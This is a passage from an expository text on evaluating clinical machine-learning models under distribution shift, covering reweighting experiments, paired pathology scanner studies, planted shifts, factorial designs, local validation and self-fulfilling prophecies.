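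When the conditions hold, the analyst learns that a particular distribution changed and roughly how much the change lowered the model's performance. Identifying the process behind the change requires people who know the hospital. In San Francisco, clinicians connected two diagnosis codes to substance use among their heart-failure patients. At the safety-net hospital, the researchers had to read the data-extraction procedure because they could not tell from the extracted numbers whether patients had made more emergency visits or someone had counted the visits differently.

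## Controlled experiments: changing one thing at a time

When the researchers behind SHIFT corrected the count of emergency visits and repeated their test, they ran a small experiment, because nothing else had changed. In its simplest form, an experiment of this kind compares a model's loss on the same patients with and without one change:

effect = average of ℓ(f(x′), y) − average of ℓ(f(x), y)

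Here x is a patient's original record and x′ is the same record after the change. Differences between patients cannot contribute to the effect, because the original and changed records come from the same patients.

A controlled experiment shows what a change would do to the model, but not whether the change happened at a particular hospital. Suppose developers blur a set of chest X-rays and find that a model's error rises by 6 points, the same rise that one hospital reported. Blurring could explain the hospital's problem, but only if its X-rays are that blurred, which someone has to check by looking at them. The Scottish breast-screening case was convincing partly because the dated upgrades showed that a change had happened, and the simulated sharpening of mammograms showed what such a change would do to the model.

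### Reweighting existing records

The cheapest experiment changes how often things happen in data that a hospital already has. Subbaswamy and colleagues sort the variables into three groups. The immutable variables, Z, keep their distribution. The mutable variables, W, may become more or less common among patients with the same Z. The remaining variables, V, depend on W and Z as before. The joint distribution then has three factors:

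P(Z) · P(W | Z) · P(V | W, Z)

The analyst replaces only P(W | Z), the distribution of W given Z, with a new distribution, Q(W | Z). For example, to study how doctors order lactate tests, W could be whether a patient had the test, and Z could be the patient's age, sex and sepsis status. The simulated hospital then has the same mix of ages, sexes and sepsis cases as the real one, but its doctors order lactate tests differently.

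Ordering habits can vary in endless ways, so the method searches for the most harmful ones. The analyst chooses a fraction of the patients, such as half, and the method finds the half with the highest average loss, called the worst-case subsample. It can select patients only by W and Z. It must also take the same fraction of each kind of patient defined by Z, because otherwise it could make the model look worse just by choosing more people with sepsis.

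Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients of the same age and sex.

| Patients | Number | Model's error |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis, tested | 60 | 20% |
| Sepsis, not tested | 40 | 50% |
| No sepsis, tested | 180 | 15% |
| No sepsis, not tested | 720 | 5% |

The worst half must contain 50 patients with sepsis (all 40 untested and 10 tested) and 450 without (all 180 tested and 270 untested). The error in this half is 12.5%, compared with 9.5% overall. If that is acceptable, the model can withstand any change in ordering that at most doubles how often doctors test, or don't test, each kind of patient.

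Subbaswamy and colleagues applied the method to a sepsis model trained on emergency-department records from one hospital, with 10,000 patients held out for the evaluation. They then checked the method's estimate at a second hospital in the same network, where doctors ordered lactate tests about twice as often.

| | First hospital | Second hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Patient encounters | 278,947 | 96,574 |
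| Had a lactate test | 11% | 23% |
| Had sepsis | 2.1% | 2.8% |
| Women | 42% | 39% |

At the first hospital, the worst-case subsample with a 23% ordering rate contained 39% of the patients. If nothing but the ordering had changed, the model should have been at least as accurate at the second hospital as in this subsample. Its accuracy at the second hospital was lower than at the first, but roughly equal to the worst-case estimate and well within the 95% confidence interval.

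This agreement is encouraging because the estimate used no data from the second hospital. But the worst case is a lower limit on accuracy, so any higher accuracy would also have agreed with it. Sepsis was also a third more common at the second hospital, so test ordering was not the only difference. A model that never diagnosed sepsis would be right about 97.9% of patients at the first hospital and 97.2% at the second, a fall of 0.7 percentage points unrelated to lactate tests. Subbaswamy and colleagues describe the loss from a doubled ordering rate as small, so the difference in prevalence could account for a good part of the loss.

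Developers can also use the method to compare models. A second sepsis model, which the researchers had trained to withstand changes in test ordering, did significantly better than the ordinary one when the subsample was a tenth of the patients or fewer. The ordinary model still outperformed qSOFA, a simple bedside score, in subsamples of every size. In the smaller subsamples, where performance was worse, having a test was less closely related to having sepsis. The researchers concluded that the ordinary model would do worse at hospitals that test widely instead of selectively, and suggested that a warning label could include findings like this.

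Reweighting cannot reproduce situations that never occur in the records, and it cannot reveal what an untested patient's lactate would have been. To simulate wider testing, the method gives more weight to patients whom doctors did test. If doctors chose patients who looked ill, the simulated hospital contains more ill-looking patients, while a real hospital that tested everyone would get many more normal results. Subbaswamy and colleagues note that the simulation matches a real policy change only if Z includes whatever influenced both the test ordering and the later variables. A doctor's impression of the patient can be one such influence, and it is often missing from the record.

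### Keeping a simulated shift plausible

A search for the worst case can find a hospital that could not exist. In the example above, the worst fifth of the patients consists of 20 untested people with sepsis and 180 tested people without it. The error is 18.5%, but no hospital tests only people without the disease. Thams, Oberst and Sontag (2022), in *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets*, give a similar example and point out that it is often hard to know what subsample size is plausible.

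Their alternative is to describe the shift with a few parameters and limit how far each one can move. For test ordering, the new probability of a test is

logit P(test) = η + δ₁ for patients with sepsis

logit P(test) = η + δ₀ for patients without sepsis

where η is the log-odds of a test at the source for patients of that age and disease status. Setting both δs to 0 reproduces the source. The allowed combinations of δ₁ and δ₀ define a set of hospitals, called a parametric robustness set, and the method searches this set for the highest loss.

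An analyst might decide that a hospital could at most double or halve the odds that a patient is tested, which limits each δ to between −0.69 and 0.69. In the example, the worst allowed change lowers testing from 60% to 43% among patients with sepsis and raises it from 20% to 33% among the others. The error rises from 9.5% to 11.2%, still far below the 18.5% in the worst fifth.

Differences between real hospitals can help set the limits. At the two hospitals in the sepsis study, the odds of a lactate test differed by a factor of 2.4, so a limit of 2 would have been slightly too strict.

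Several distributions can also shift at once, such as the patients' ages and the ordering of tests. However, the search only covers changes of the form the analyst has written down. If doctors at the new hospital order fewer tests at night, a shift that depends only on sepsis will not reveal the effect. Large shifts also make the estimate unstable, because a few patients get very large weights. For small shifts, Thams and colleagues avoid reweighting by approximating the loss with a quadratic function of the δs. This gave more reliable estimates than reweighting when they tested it on a model that classifies gender from images, but that is little evidence of how well it would work with hospital records.

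### One specimen on several scanners

Reweighting can't correct for a new scanner if the source hospital never used that scanner. Researchers can instead measure the same patient or specimen on both machines. Volunteers can travel between hospitals for repeated MRI scans, though repeated CT scans would expose them to needless radiation. Tissue on a glass slide is easier to compare because a laboratory can rescan the same slide as often as needed.

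Pairing the measurements also reduces the effect of chance. Suppose a model misreads 50 of 500 slides from an old scanner and 65 of 500 from a new one, a difference of 3 percentage points. If the two sets of slides come from different patients, the standard error is about 2 points, so chance could easily explain the difference. If both scanners are used on the same 500 slides, and the model's reading changes from right to wrong on 20 and from wrong to right on 5, the standard error is about 1 point.

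In *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation*, Chai, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a paired experiment on 14 types of soft-tissue tumour and similar-looking conditions. Pathologists diagnose these from thin slices of tissue stained with two dyes, haematoxylin and eosin. They tested ResNet50, an older type of neural network, and six pathology foundation models, which are large neural networks trained on huge collections of tissue images, mostly without diagnoses. A foundation model turns each image into features, and a much smaller classifier learns to make the diagnosis from them.

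One hospital's laboratory stained all the slides in the scanner experiment. The researchers took eight slides of each tumour type and scanned them on scanners from three manufacturers. For each foundation model, they trained one classifier per scanner, using the same slides. They then tested every classifier on the same 280 images from an Aperio scanner.

Overall, the classifiers did best when their training images also came from the Aperio scanner. With training images from the other two scanners, accuracy fell noticeably for ResNet50 and the foundation models CONCH, Virchow and PRISM, but stayed high for the foundation models TITAN and UNI-v2. The slides and diagnoses were identical, so only the scanner or chance variation in training can explain a difference between classifiers built on the same foundation model. Chance may matter because each classifier was trained on only about 112 slides.

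An unpaired test in the same study is harder to interpret. Chai and colleagues trained classifiers on slides stained by one laboratory, then tested them on 813 slides from other patients, most stained at other hospitals. They scanned all these slides on Aperio machines too. Average accuracy across the tumour types fell from 0.93 to 0.87 with TITAN, from 0.94 to 0.84 with UNI-v2, and from 0.82 to 0.47 with ResNet50.

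The researchers plausibly attribute the fall to staining, and accuracy improved significantly for four of the seven models when the training data included 121 more slides from the same varied collection. But the patients had also changed. Other hospitals may have sent some of these slides to a specialist centre because the diagnosis was difficult, and training on more such slides would help with difficult cases as well as unfamiliar stains.

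Another part of the study could separate the two explanations. The researchers cut adjacent slices from one tumour of each type and sent them to 30 British hospital laboratories for staining. They then scanned the slides on all three machines, which gave 1,243 images. They used these images to study colours and features but did not report diagnostic accuracy. Within each tumour type, UNI-v2's features grouped by scanner, while TITAN's hardly did. Neither model's features grouped by staining laboratory. This is some evidence against staining as the main cause of the drop on other hospitals' slides, but the comparison relied on two-dimensional plots, which can hide differences that a classifier would use.

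### Separating the tissue from the laboratory

Few researchers can send the same tumour to 30 laboratories. *Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology* (Kömen, de Jong and colleagues, 2025) introduces PathoROB, a benchmark that instead uses existing images from 34 medical centres. The images cover 28 biological classes, such as normal and cancerous tissue.

In an ordinary archive, one centre may contribute mostly cancers and another mostly healthy tissue, so a model can predict the diagnosis by recognising the centre. PathoROB balances the numbers of images across combinations of class and centre. This removes the shortcut from the test data, so researchers can measure separately how much a model's features reflect the tissue and how much they reflect the centre.

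In a benchmark that BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute, helped to develop, the features of all 20 foundation models strongly reflected which hospital an image came from. According to BIFOLD, these features were enough to identify the hospital with 88–98% accuracy. In one extreme case, a classifier confidently labelled clearly malignant tissue as normal because the image came from a hospital it had associated with healthy tissue.

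PathoROB summarises the balance between tissue and centre in a robustness index, which examines the images whose features are most similar to those of a given image. An early version appeared in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025). In the form that *Benchmarking histopathology foundation models in a multi-center dataset for skin cancer subtyping* (2025) gives, it is

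index = neighbours of the same biological class / neighbours from the same centre

with both counts added up over all images. If 15 of an average image's 25 nearest neighbours show the same class and 20 come from the same centre, the index is 0.75. Only one of the ten models in the early study scored above 1, and only slightly.

PathoROB scores ranged from 0.463 to 0.877, according to *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), and no model was fully robust. Models with more training data tended to score higher (correlation 0.69). Standardising the stain colours and correcting the features for differences between centres reduced the performance drops but did not eliminate them. Further training in *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) raised the average index of ten models from 0.72 to 0.87, and their performance on other tasks also improved.

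The balanced design separates the effect of biology from that of the medical centre as a whole, but it cannot show which of a centre's practices affected the features, because cutting, staining and scanning all change together between centres. The patients may differ too, since two hospitals can have tumours of the same class at different stages. A low index is a warning about the features, but it does not measure lost accuracy. A classifier is unlikely to rely on the hospital's signature if hospital and diagnosis were unrelated in its training data.

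### Planting a shift in the data

Researchers can create a shift themselves in digital records, so they know exactly what changed and by how much. Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2021) did this with intensive-care data from the eICU database in *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings*. They trained models on patients from three American regions to predict death in hospital, then tested the models on patients from the South.

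Before the researchers introduced a shift, moving an ordinary model to the South caused no loss in performance. Its AUROC there was 0.879, compared with 0.852 for a model trained on Southern patients. To create the shift, the researchers added an artificial yes-or-no input that matched the outcome for most training patients but was wrong for 90% of patients in the South.

| Average share of training patients for whom the added input was wrong | AUROC in the South |
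|---|---|
| 10% | 0.305 |
| 30% | 0.694 |
| 50% | 0.865 |
| No added input | 0.879 |

The rest of the data stayed the same, so the added input must have caused these losses. When the input predicted the outcome well in training, the model relied on it so heavily that its ranking of Southern patients was worse than chance.

The researchers also created sampling bias by removing selected patients. In the altered Midwestern data, 80% of the men and 5% of the women died, while in the South 10% of the men and 50% of the women did. The model's AUROC in the South was 0.766 without patients' sex as an input and 0.652 with it. The information about sex was accurate, but including it made the model worse because the relationship between sex and death was reversed in the new data.

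Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues also tested seven training methods meant to prevent this kind of reliance. The methods helped significantly only when the planted pattern was extreme, and even then the models performed poorly. On real chest X-rays from a new hospital, none consistently did better than ordinary training.

The researchers acknowledge that their planted shifts were simpler and more extreme than real ones. No real laboratory test is right 90% of the time in three regions and wrong 90% of the time in a fourth. The benchmark is therefore good evidence that models can fail in this way, but it does not measure how often they do.

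Some later experiments based the size of the planted change on real measurements. Schoenpflug, van den Berg and colleagues (2026), in *A protocol for evaluating robustness to H&E staining variation*, measured stains in a library of tissue images covering 11 staining procedures and seven scanners. They then digitally altered slides from 738 patients with colorectal cancer to match the extremes of that library, without changing the shapes of the cells and tissues. They changed only the strength of the stains in two versions of the slides, and only the similarity between the two dyes' colours in two others.

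The researchers ran 306 models on the original slides and the four altered versions. The models predict microsatellite instability, a sign of faulty DNA repair that can affect a patient's treatment. Across the five versions, AUROC varied by 0.007 for the steadiest model and 0.079 for the least steady. More accurate models tended to be slightly steadier, but the correlation was weak (−0.28), so a hospital could not safely choose a stable model by accuracy alone.

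Experiments that deliberately introduce changes have also become common outside pathology. *(Be Cautious!) Bio-Foundation Models Are Not Yet Robust to Biologically Plausible Perturbations* reports 2,128 experiments on 11 biological models, most of which were vulnerable to small, realistic errors in their data.

### New patients or a broken data feed

A hospital may notice a change in a model's inputs weeks or months before it learns the patients' outcomes. If recorded lactate levels fall, the patients may be less ill, or the software may be filling in missing results with low values. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* proposes experiments to estimate the effect of each kind of change. Its main examples are not clinical, but hospitals have the same problem.

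The method starts with older records whose outcomes are known. Analysts use the data system's logs to find faults, such as a failed link between two tables, and reproduce them in the old records. They then reweight those records to resemble the current population, using only variables that the faults did not affect. Running the model on these altered records gives an estimate of its current performance. To estimate how much repairing one fault would help, the analysts undo only that fault in the records and run the model again.

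An example from music streaming shows why it matters which kind of change occurred. Researchers used different assumptions to estimate the F1 score of a model that predicts which customers will not renew their subscriptions. The F1 score combines missed cases and false alarms on a scale from 0 to 1. The table shows the average error of each estimate.

| What really changed | Assuming no change | Assuming only the customers changed | Assuming only the data feed changed |
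|---|---|---|---|
| Customers became less active | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| The feed lost half the activity records | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

An estimate was accurate only when its assumption was right. When the assumption was wrong, the estimate was worse than one that assumed no change.

Reproducing both the fault and the population change usually gave better accuracy estimates than reproducing only one. The researchers planted faults in 12 public datasets whose populations also differed. When the fault was missing data, the average error in estimated accuracy was 3.4 percentage points if they assumed no change, 2.7 if they reproduced only the fault, 2.5 if they reproduced only the population change, and 1.7 if they reproduced both.

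These tests had advantages that a hospital would lack. The researchers had planted the faults, so they knew what to reproduce, and they assigned missing values at random. In a hospital, whether a value is missing may depend on how ill the patient is. Reweighting also assumes that patients who look the same on the chosen variables have the same risk as before. In the streaming example, the method missed a sharp fall in performance in a week when the share of customers who left nearly doubled, and the researchers could not establish why.

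### When harmless changes do harm together

One objection to all these experiments is that changing one thing at a time is artificial. Hospitals replace equipment, change procedures and receive different patients in the same year, and these changes may interact. A model could pass a test of each change and still fail when the changes occur together.

The streaming example is good evidence for this objection. One faulty update had recorded customers' payments in the wrong units, and in the ninth week, correcting it would have improved the model far more than any other repair. But an analysis that reproduced the faults without the change in customers estimated that the correction would make the model slightly worse.

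The staining experiment has a related weakness. Schoenpflug and colleagues changed colour and strength separately, but in the library of real stains, the procedures that gave the two dyes more distinct colours also tended to stain the tissue less strongly. Their results may therefore understate or overstate the effect of a laboratory's switch to a new procedure.

However, experiments can still be useful if they test changes in combination. A factorial design tests every combination of the chosen changes. Suppose a sepsis model uses lactate when a patient has a lactate result and temperature otherwise. At the source hospital, every patient has a lactate result, and the model's error is 10%. Its error is also 10% among patients without a result. A hospital is considering two changes, measuring lactate in only half of its patients and buying new thermometers. The new thermometers would read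 too low, which would raise the error to 30% when the model uses temperature.

| | Old thermometers | New thermometers |
|---|---|---|
| Lactate for every patient | 10% | 10% |
| Lactate for half the patients | 10% | 20% |

The new thermometers alone do no harm, because the model never uses temperature when it has lactate. Fewer lactate tests alone do no harm either, because temperature is a good substitute. Together, the changes leave half the patients with an error of 10% and half with an error of 30%, for an average of 20%. The interaction is the part of the change that the two separate effects cannot explain:

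interaction = both − thermometers only − lactate only + neither

In this case it is 20 − 10 − 10 + 10 = 10 percentage points, the whole of the rise.

Testing one change at a time would leave out the bottom-right cell and suggest that the model was safe. External validation at a hospital that had made both changes would produce only the figure in that cell, without showing where the extra errors came from. The factorial experiment fills in all four cells using the same patients. It also shows that either restoring the lactate tests or replacing the thermometers would alone return the error to 10%. Shapley values would assign each change 5 points, half the reduction in error that either repair would achieve.

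As with the hybrids behind Shapley values, the number of combinations grows quickly, and ten changes with two settings each need 1,024 runs. Running them all may be manageable when the changes are edits to stored records. If it isn't, analysts can test all 45 pairs of the ten changes or use a fractional factorial design, which runs a chosen subset of the combinations. Both approaches can miss harm that appears only when three or more changes occur together.

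Physical experiments are more expensive, but Chai and colleagues have already made slides for one. Their 30 laboratories and three scanners form a factorial design, and the team is releasing the images. Other researchers could use them to measure whether a difficult stain does more harm on one scanner than on another. The slides include only one tumour of each type, though, so the result might not hold for other patients.

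Factorial experiments test only the changes that researchers include, so researchers have to choose changes that fit the place where the hospital will use the model. Editing old records also cannot show how people would react to a change. If doctors stopped trusting the new thermometers, they might order more lactate tests, and the error could fall back towards 10%. Evidence about such reactions has to come from changes in real hospitals, including changes with known dates, but other things may have changed at the same time.

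## Evidence matched to deployment: what each claim about generalisation needs

When developers say a model generalises, they may mean that it works at one new hospital, that it will work at most hospitals, or that it will keep working after a change of equipment. These claims need different evidence, so testers should start with a written specification of where, for whom and for how long the model has to work, and which changes it should withstand.

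For hospital B's sepsis score, the specification might look like this:

| Item | Hospital B's sepsis score |
|---|---|
| Site | The adult wards, but not intensive care or the emergency department |
| Patients | All adults, including those on chemotherapy |
| Equipment | The present lactate analyser, thermometers and record system |
| Workflow | An alert goes to the ward nurse, who calls a doctor |
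| Outcome | Sepsis within 24 hours, confirmed by a review of the patient's chart |
| Time span | One year from the day the alerts start |
| Expected changes | New thermometers in the spring, and lactate tests for fewer patients |
| Required performance | Alerts for at least 75% of sepsis cases, with at most five false alerts for each true one |

Each line rules out some evidence that might otherwise look relevant. A good result against billing codes does not show that the score finds the cases a chart review would confirm, and a result from intensive care is weak evidence about the wards. B's analysts also need to set the required performance before they see any results, or they may be tempted to accept whatever figure they get.

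The expected changes are the hardest part to test because B has not made them yet. B's records, however many patients they cover, cannot show how the score would perform with the new thermometers.

### Naming the changes in advance

Published models often come with little evidence about such changes. Xian, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness tests for biomedical foundation models should tailor to specifications*, examined more than 50 biomedical foundation models, including language models and models that combine text with images. They found no robustness tests for 31.4% of the models. The most common evidence, found for 33.3%, was consistent performance on several datasets. Only 9.8% had results from external sites, and 5.9% had results on shifted data. These percentages fit a total of 51 models, which would mean that five had results from external sites.

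Consistent results across datasets are convenient evidence, but Xian and colleagues point out that the relationships between the datasets are generally unknown. For example, all of them might come from one brand of scanner.

They propose that developers write a robustness specification (a list of the changes most likely to matter) for each task and turn every item into a few quantitative tests. To write an item, developers need to know what could degrade the model and which performance measure they want to protect. One of their two invented examples is a program that drafts reports from MRI scans. Its developers would test it on scanners from the four leading manufacturers, on different contrasts and resolutions, on cropped images and on common imaging artefacts. They would also try conversations of up to 15 turns, typing errors, and images that are not MRI scans. The program may refuse the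 task if the image quality is too low.

In much robustness research, the tester searches for the most damaging alteration within a fixed mathematical distance of the original, such as a limited number of changed characters in a text. This can produce statistical guarantees, but the worst alteration may be one that would never occur in a hospital. Testing from a list of priorities focuses on plausible changes instead, but misses any that nobody thought of.

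The MRI example has no pass mark, patient group or period of use, so a hospital would still have questions. It also has no item for a change in how radiologists define a finding, which would be an outcome shift. Xian and colleagues acknowledge that several kinds of degradation can affect one task at once, so a hospital would want developers to test some of the items together.

### Testing a model where it will be used

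The easiest local test is retrospective. B's analysts run the finished score on the hospital's old records, and because they already know the outcomes, they can get results within days. But the live system may supply different data, as it did for the *C. difficile* model at Michigan.

Silent running tests the live system by scoring current patients and storing the results without showing them to doctors or nurses. Analysts later compare these predicted risks with the patients' outcomes. Because staff do not see the alerts, the score cannot affect the outcomes used to judge it. For the same reason, silent running cannot show whether the alerts would help anyone or whether busy nurses would ignore them.

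To find that out, the hospital needs a prospective study in which clinicians see the model's outputs, with a plan fixed in advance. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) makes a similar distinction in draft guidance from January 2025, between tests of the model alone and reader studies, which compare how well doctors interpret images with and without it. A model of modest accuracy can still help if it catches what doctors miss. Even an accurate model may add nothing if it flags only what they have already noticed. At Michigan, the first Epic sepsis model often flagged cases that clinicians had already noticed.

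A prospective study still covers only the months in which it ran, so the hospital has to repeat the checks for as long as it uses the model.

### Should local tests replace external validation?

Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023) argue in *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation* that every hospital should test a model before using it and repeat the test at intervals. They note that vendors validate a product on a few datasets, often ones that happened to be available, and then sell it to hospitals with quite different patients and procedures. Good results on those datasets don't show that the model will work at every hospital that buys it.

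They also argue that some models should not be expected to work as well at other hospitals. Many use operational inputs, which describe how a hospital delivers care rather than the patient's biology. If a readmission model worked equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai, they write, one would have to ask how, given such different patients, protocols and records. Local tests can also measure effects that depend on how staff use a prediction, such as its cost, fairness and the disruption it causes.

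Youssef and colleagues recommend that a hospital first test the model on old records, then run it silently, and then adjust it using data from the silent phase. Software companies already monitor and update their models in a similar way, a practice known as machine learning operations, or MLOps.

Small hospitals would struggle to follow this advice. Suppose a hospital sees 60 cases of sepsis a year and its model flags 80% of them. The standard error is about 5 percentage points, so the year's data are compatible with a true figure from about 70% to 90%. If the model flagged only 65% of the next year's 60 cases, the 15-point fall would be less than two standard errors of the difference. Monthly checks would be even less precise because each would include only about five cases.

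Outcomes also arrive late. When a model predicts death within a year, checking its predictions fully takes 12 months of follow-up. If the hospital replaced its scanners six months ago, no completed check includes patients scanned on the new ones.

Each local validation check covers only the period before it, so a yearly check in Grampian could have missed the effect of the X-ray software upgrades for many months. Youssef and colleagues are therefore too generous when they describe local validation as "robust to the dynamic nature of healthcare".

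Local results do not show what caused a drop either. A drop at B from one year to the next has as many possible causes as a drop between A and B. A good result at B is weak evidence about performance at any other hospital.

Many users don't need to know what caused a drop in performance. To decide whether to switch a model on, a hospital needs to know whether it works on its own wards, but not why. The cause matters when the model fails and someone has to repair it, or when the hospital is about to change something the model may depend on.

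Youssef and colleagues would still want a local pilot even if a hospital with little data preferred to rely on good results from a similar hospital. The reasons given in *All models are local*, a longer version of the same argument, are that there are no validated measures of how similar two populations are and that two hospitals with similar patients may have very different workflows and equipment. The intensive-care and haemorrhage studies support this reasoning, since in both the overall difference between datasets was a poor guide to the loss of performance.

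*All models are local* also suggests that external validation may not be necessary, which is harder to accept. Before a hospital has run any model, it has only results from elsewhere to help it choose which one to pilot, and a prediction interval across many hospitals gives it a rough idea of what performance to expect.

The small hospital can also combine the two kinds of evidence. Suppose a model flags an average of 70% of sepsis cases at other hospitals, with a true standard deviation of 5 points between them. At the small hospital, it flags 80% of 60 cases, with a standard error of 5 points. The two figures then get equal weight, so the best estimate for this hospital is about 75%. This assumes that the hospital resembles a random draw from the others, but it makes better use of the 60 cases than treating them as the only evidence.

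### Estimating performance before the outcomes are known

A hospital may want to estimate a model's error before it has any outcomes of its own. Under a pure covariate shift, its analysts can take the model's error on each kind of patient at the source hospital and apply it to their own mix of patients. But the source hospital may be missing some outcomes too. Doctors order a troponin test for only some patients, so nobody knows how many of the others had raised troponin. This selective labels problem distorts the estimate if the model does better or worse on tested patients than on untested ones.

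*Beyond the Training Distribution* (Ulichney and Coston, 2026) develops a method that corrects for both problems at once. An invented example shows why one correction is not enough. The source has 800 younger patients and 200 older ones, and the model's error is 10% on the younger patients and 30% on the older. Doctors there test half of the younger patients and a quarter of the older ones. At the target, half of the patients are older, so the true error is 20%.

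| What the analyst corrects for | Estimated error at the target |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 12.2% |
| Which patients the source tested | 14.0% |
| The target's mix of patients | 16.7% |
| Both | 20.0% |

To make both corrections, the analyst gives each tested patient at the source a weight of

(share of such patients at the target ÷ share at the source) × (1 ÷ probability of a test at the source)

This is 0.625/0.5 = 1.25 for younger patients and 2.5/0.25 = 10 for older ones. The 400 younger and 50 older patients with test results then count as 500 younger and 500 older patients.

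Weights as large as 10 make an estimate unstable. Ulichney and Coston therefore add a second model, which predicts the loss from a patient's features. They average its predictions over the target patients and use the weighted source patients only to correct its errors. The remaining bias depends on the loss model's errors multiplied by the errors in the weights, so it stays small when both are modest.

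The method needs four assumptions:

- Among source patients with the same recorded features, a doctor's decision to order the test is unrelated to the outcome.
- Patients with the same features have the same risk at both hospitals, so p(y|x) does not change.
- Every kind of patient at the source had some chance of a test.
- No kind of patient at the target is absent, or almost absent, from the source.

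Ulichney and Coston tried the method on the eICU database. They trained a model at a hospital with a fairly average mix of patients and chose three target hospitals whose patients differed in age, race or ethnicity. In one set of tests, they kept the real patients' features but simulated the outcomes and the doctors' testing decisions, so they knew the true error. Their method had the least bias at all three targets, but its advantage in overall accuracy was less clear. Correcting only for the patient mix did about as well at one hospital, as did correcting only for selective testing at another. At the third, the uncertainty was too large to tell which method was best.

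They then turned to real laboratory results, including troponin and BNP, a hormone that rises in heart failure. For BNP at two of the three targets, the new estimate of the model's error was significantly higher than the uncorrected estimate from the source. Nobody can check which estimate was right, because the untested patients have no results.

The first assumption is also open to doubt in this case. A doctor who orders a BNP test has often noticed breathlessness or swollen legs, but the recorded features included only demographics, admission details and the type of intensive-care unit.

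Ulichney and Coston also violated the assumptions one at a time in artificial data. Their method worked fairly well when some patients had little chance of a test and when the two hospitals overlapped poorly. It became increasingly biased when a hidden factor influenced both testing and outcomes, and when p(y|x) differed between the hospitals. Those last two problems violate the assumptions that the available data cannot directly test. An estimate like this can help a hospital decide whether to pilot a model, but it is a poor substitute for the pilot's results.

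### When a model changes the outcomes it predicts

Once staff see a model's predictions, those predictions can affect the model's measured performance. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) shows that measured performance can then improve while patients' outcomes get worse.

In a hypothetical example, a hospital wants to give palliative radiotherapy, which has side effects, to fewer patients with end-stage cancer. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour grows. It then reserves the treatment for patients with the longest predicted survival, whose tumours grow slowly. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withholds it from the patients who would have benefited.

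The table below uses invented numbers to compare what happens to the AUROC of the radiotherapy model and of a sepsis alert that leads doctors to give high-risk patients antibiotics early. Each model divides its patients into two groups of 100, and only one group's treatment changes.

| Model and period | Group whose treatment changes | Other group | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiotherapy model, before use | 50% survive | 70% survive | 0.60 |
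| Radiotherapy model, in use | 30% survive | 70% survive | 0.70 |
| Sepsis alert, before use | 40% develop sepsis | 10% develop sepsis | 0.70 |
| Sepsis alert, in use | 20% develop sepsis | 10% develop sepsis | 0.60 |

With the radiotherapy model in use, 20 more patients die within six months, and the AUROC rises because the deaths widen the gap between the two groups. The sepsis alert prevents 20 cases, and its AUROC falls because the groups have become more alike. A hospital that judged the models by their AUROCs would wrongly keep the radiotherapy model instead of the sepsis alert.

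In simulations, van Amsterdam and colleagues found that a harmful model's AUROC could rise by more than 0.1 even without an extreme treatment effect. They also give a rule for working out after deployment whether a model did harm, based on whether the hospital used to treat everyone or no one, whether the predicted outcome is good or bad, and whether the AUROC went up or down. The rule holds only in a simple setting with one yes-or-no feature, uniform treatment in the past, and the same mix of patients before and after deployment, which few hospitals could be sure of.

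Calibration would change in both of these cases. The radiotherapy model predicts 50% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, but only 30% of them now survive. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is well calibrated before and during use, either treatment has not changed or it has changed only for patients on whom it has no effect. They conclude that such a model is useless for treatment decisions.

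That conclusion is too strong. Suppose slow-growing tumours do not respond to radiotherapy, and the hospital had withdrawn it from those patients instead. Survival would have stayed the same in both groups, and so would the model's calibration, but 100 patients would have avoided the side effects.

These effects complicate the advice to keep retraining a model on local data. If B retrained the sepsis alert on records from the period when it was in use, the new version would predict a 20% risk for high-risk patients. With an alert threshold of 25%, the alerts would stop, doctors would no longer give these patients early antibiotics, and their risk would return to 40%.

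Van Amsterdam and colleagues consider a cluster randomised trial the best test of whether access to a model helps patients. Researchers randomly assign groups of caregivers to have access to the model or not, then compare their patients' outcomes. Comparing outcomes before and after the model is introduced provides weaker evidence, because other policies may change in the same period. The trial is not designed to explain why the model is less accurate at one hospital than at another.

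### Which evidence supports which claim

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What could still make it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The model works here now | Silent running followed by a prospective study, with enough local cases | Something may have changed since the last patients with known outcomes |
| It will work at similar hospitals | Tests at many varied hospitals, with a prediction interval | The next hospital may differ in a way that none of the others did |
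| It withstands a named change | An experiment that makes this change, at a realistic size, on the same patients, both alone and with other expected changes | Staff may respond to the real change in ways the experiment cannot reproduce |
| This change caused the drop | Evidence that the change happened here, and that making or reversing it accounts for a drop of this size | Another change on the same date may have contributed |
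| It will keep working | Repeated checks, a log of changes at the hospital, and a rule for when to stop using the model | Harm can occur between checks, and no test done today can rule it out |

Strong evidence for one claim may not support another. Researchers can explain the jumps in Mia's recall rate in Grampian, but that does not show that Mia is fit for use there. Epic's second sepsis model did well at four health systems, but nobody knows why its results differed between them.

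A log of changes takes little effort to keep, and without one a hospital may never be able to explain a drop in performance. The study of lung failure after thymus surgery had no consistent record of changes.

### What regulators ask for

The FDA's draft guidance covers some of this evidence. The agency generally wants manufacturers to test a model at sites that played no part in its development and to explain any differences between the development and test data. It also wants separate results by site, equipment and patient group. Where the risk justifies it, manufacturers should assess how the model performs under "reasonably foreseeable changes in input data and conditions of use". A list like the one Xian and colleagues propose would be a sensible way to do this.

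The agency suggests that at least three geographically diverse US sites may be appropriate for clinical validation. Testing at three sites can show that a model depends on one hospital's practices, but three are too few to usefully predict its performance at a fourth. The t multiplier in the 95% prediction interval is 12.7 with three hospitals, compared with 2.31 with ten.

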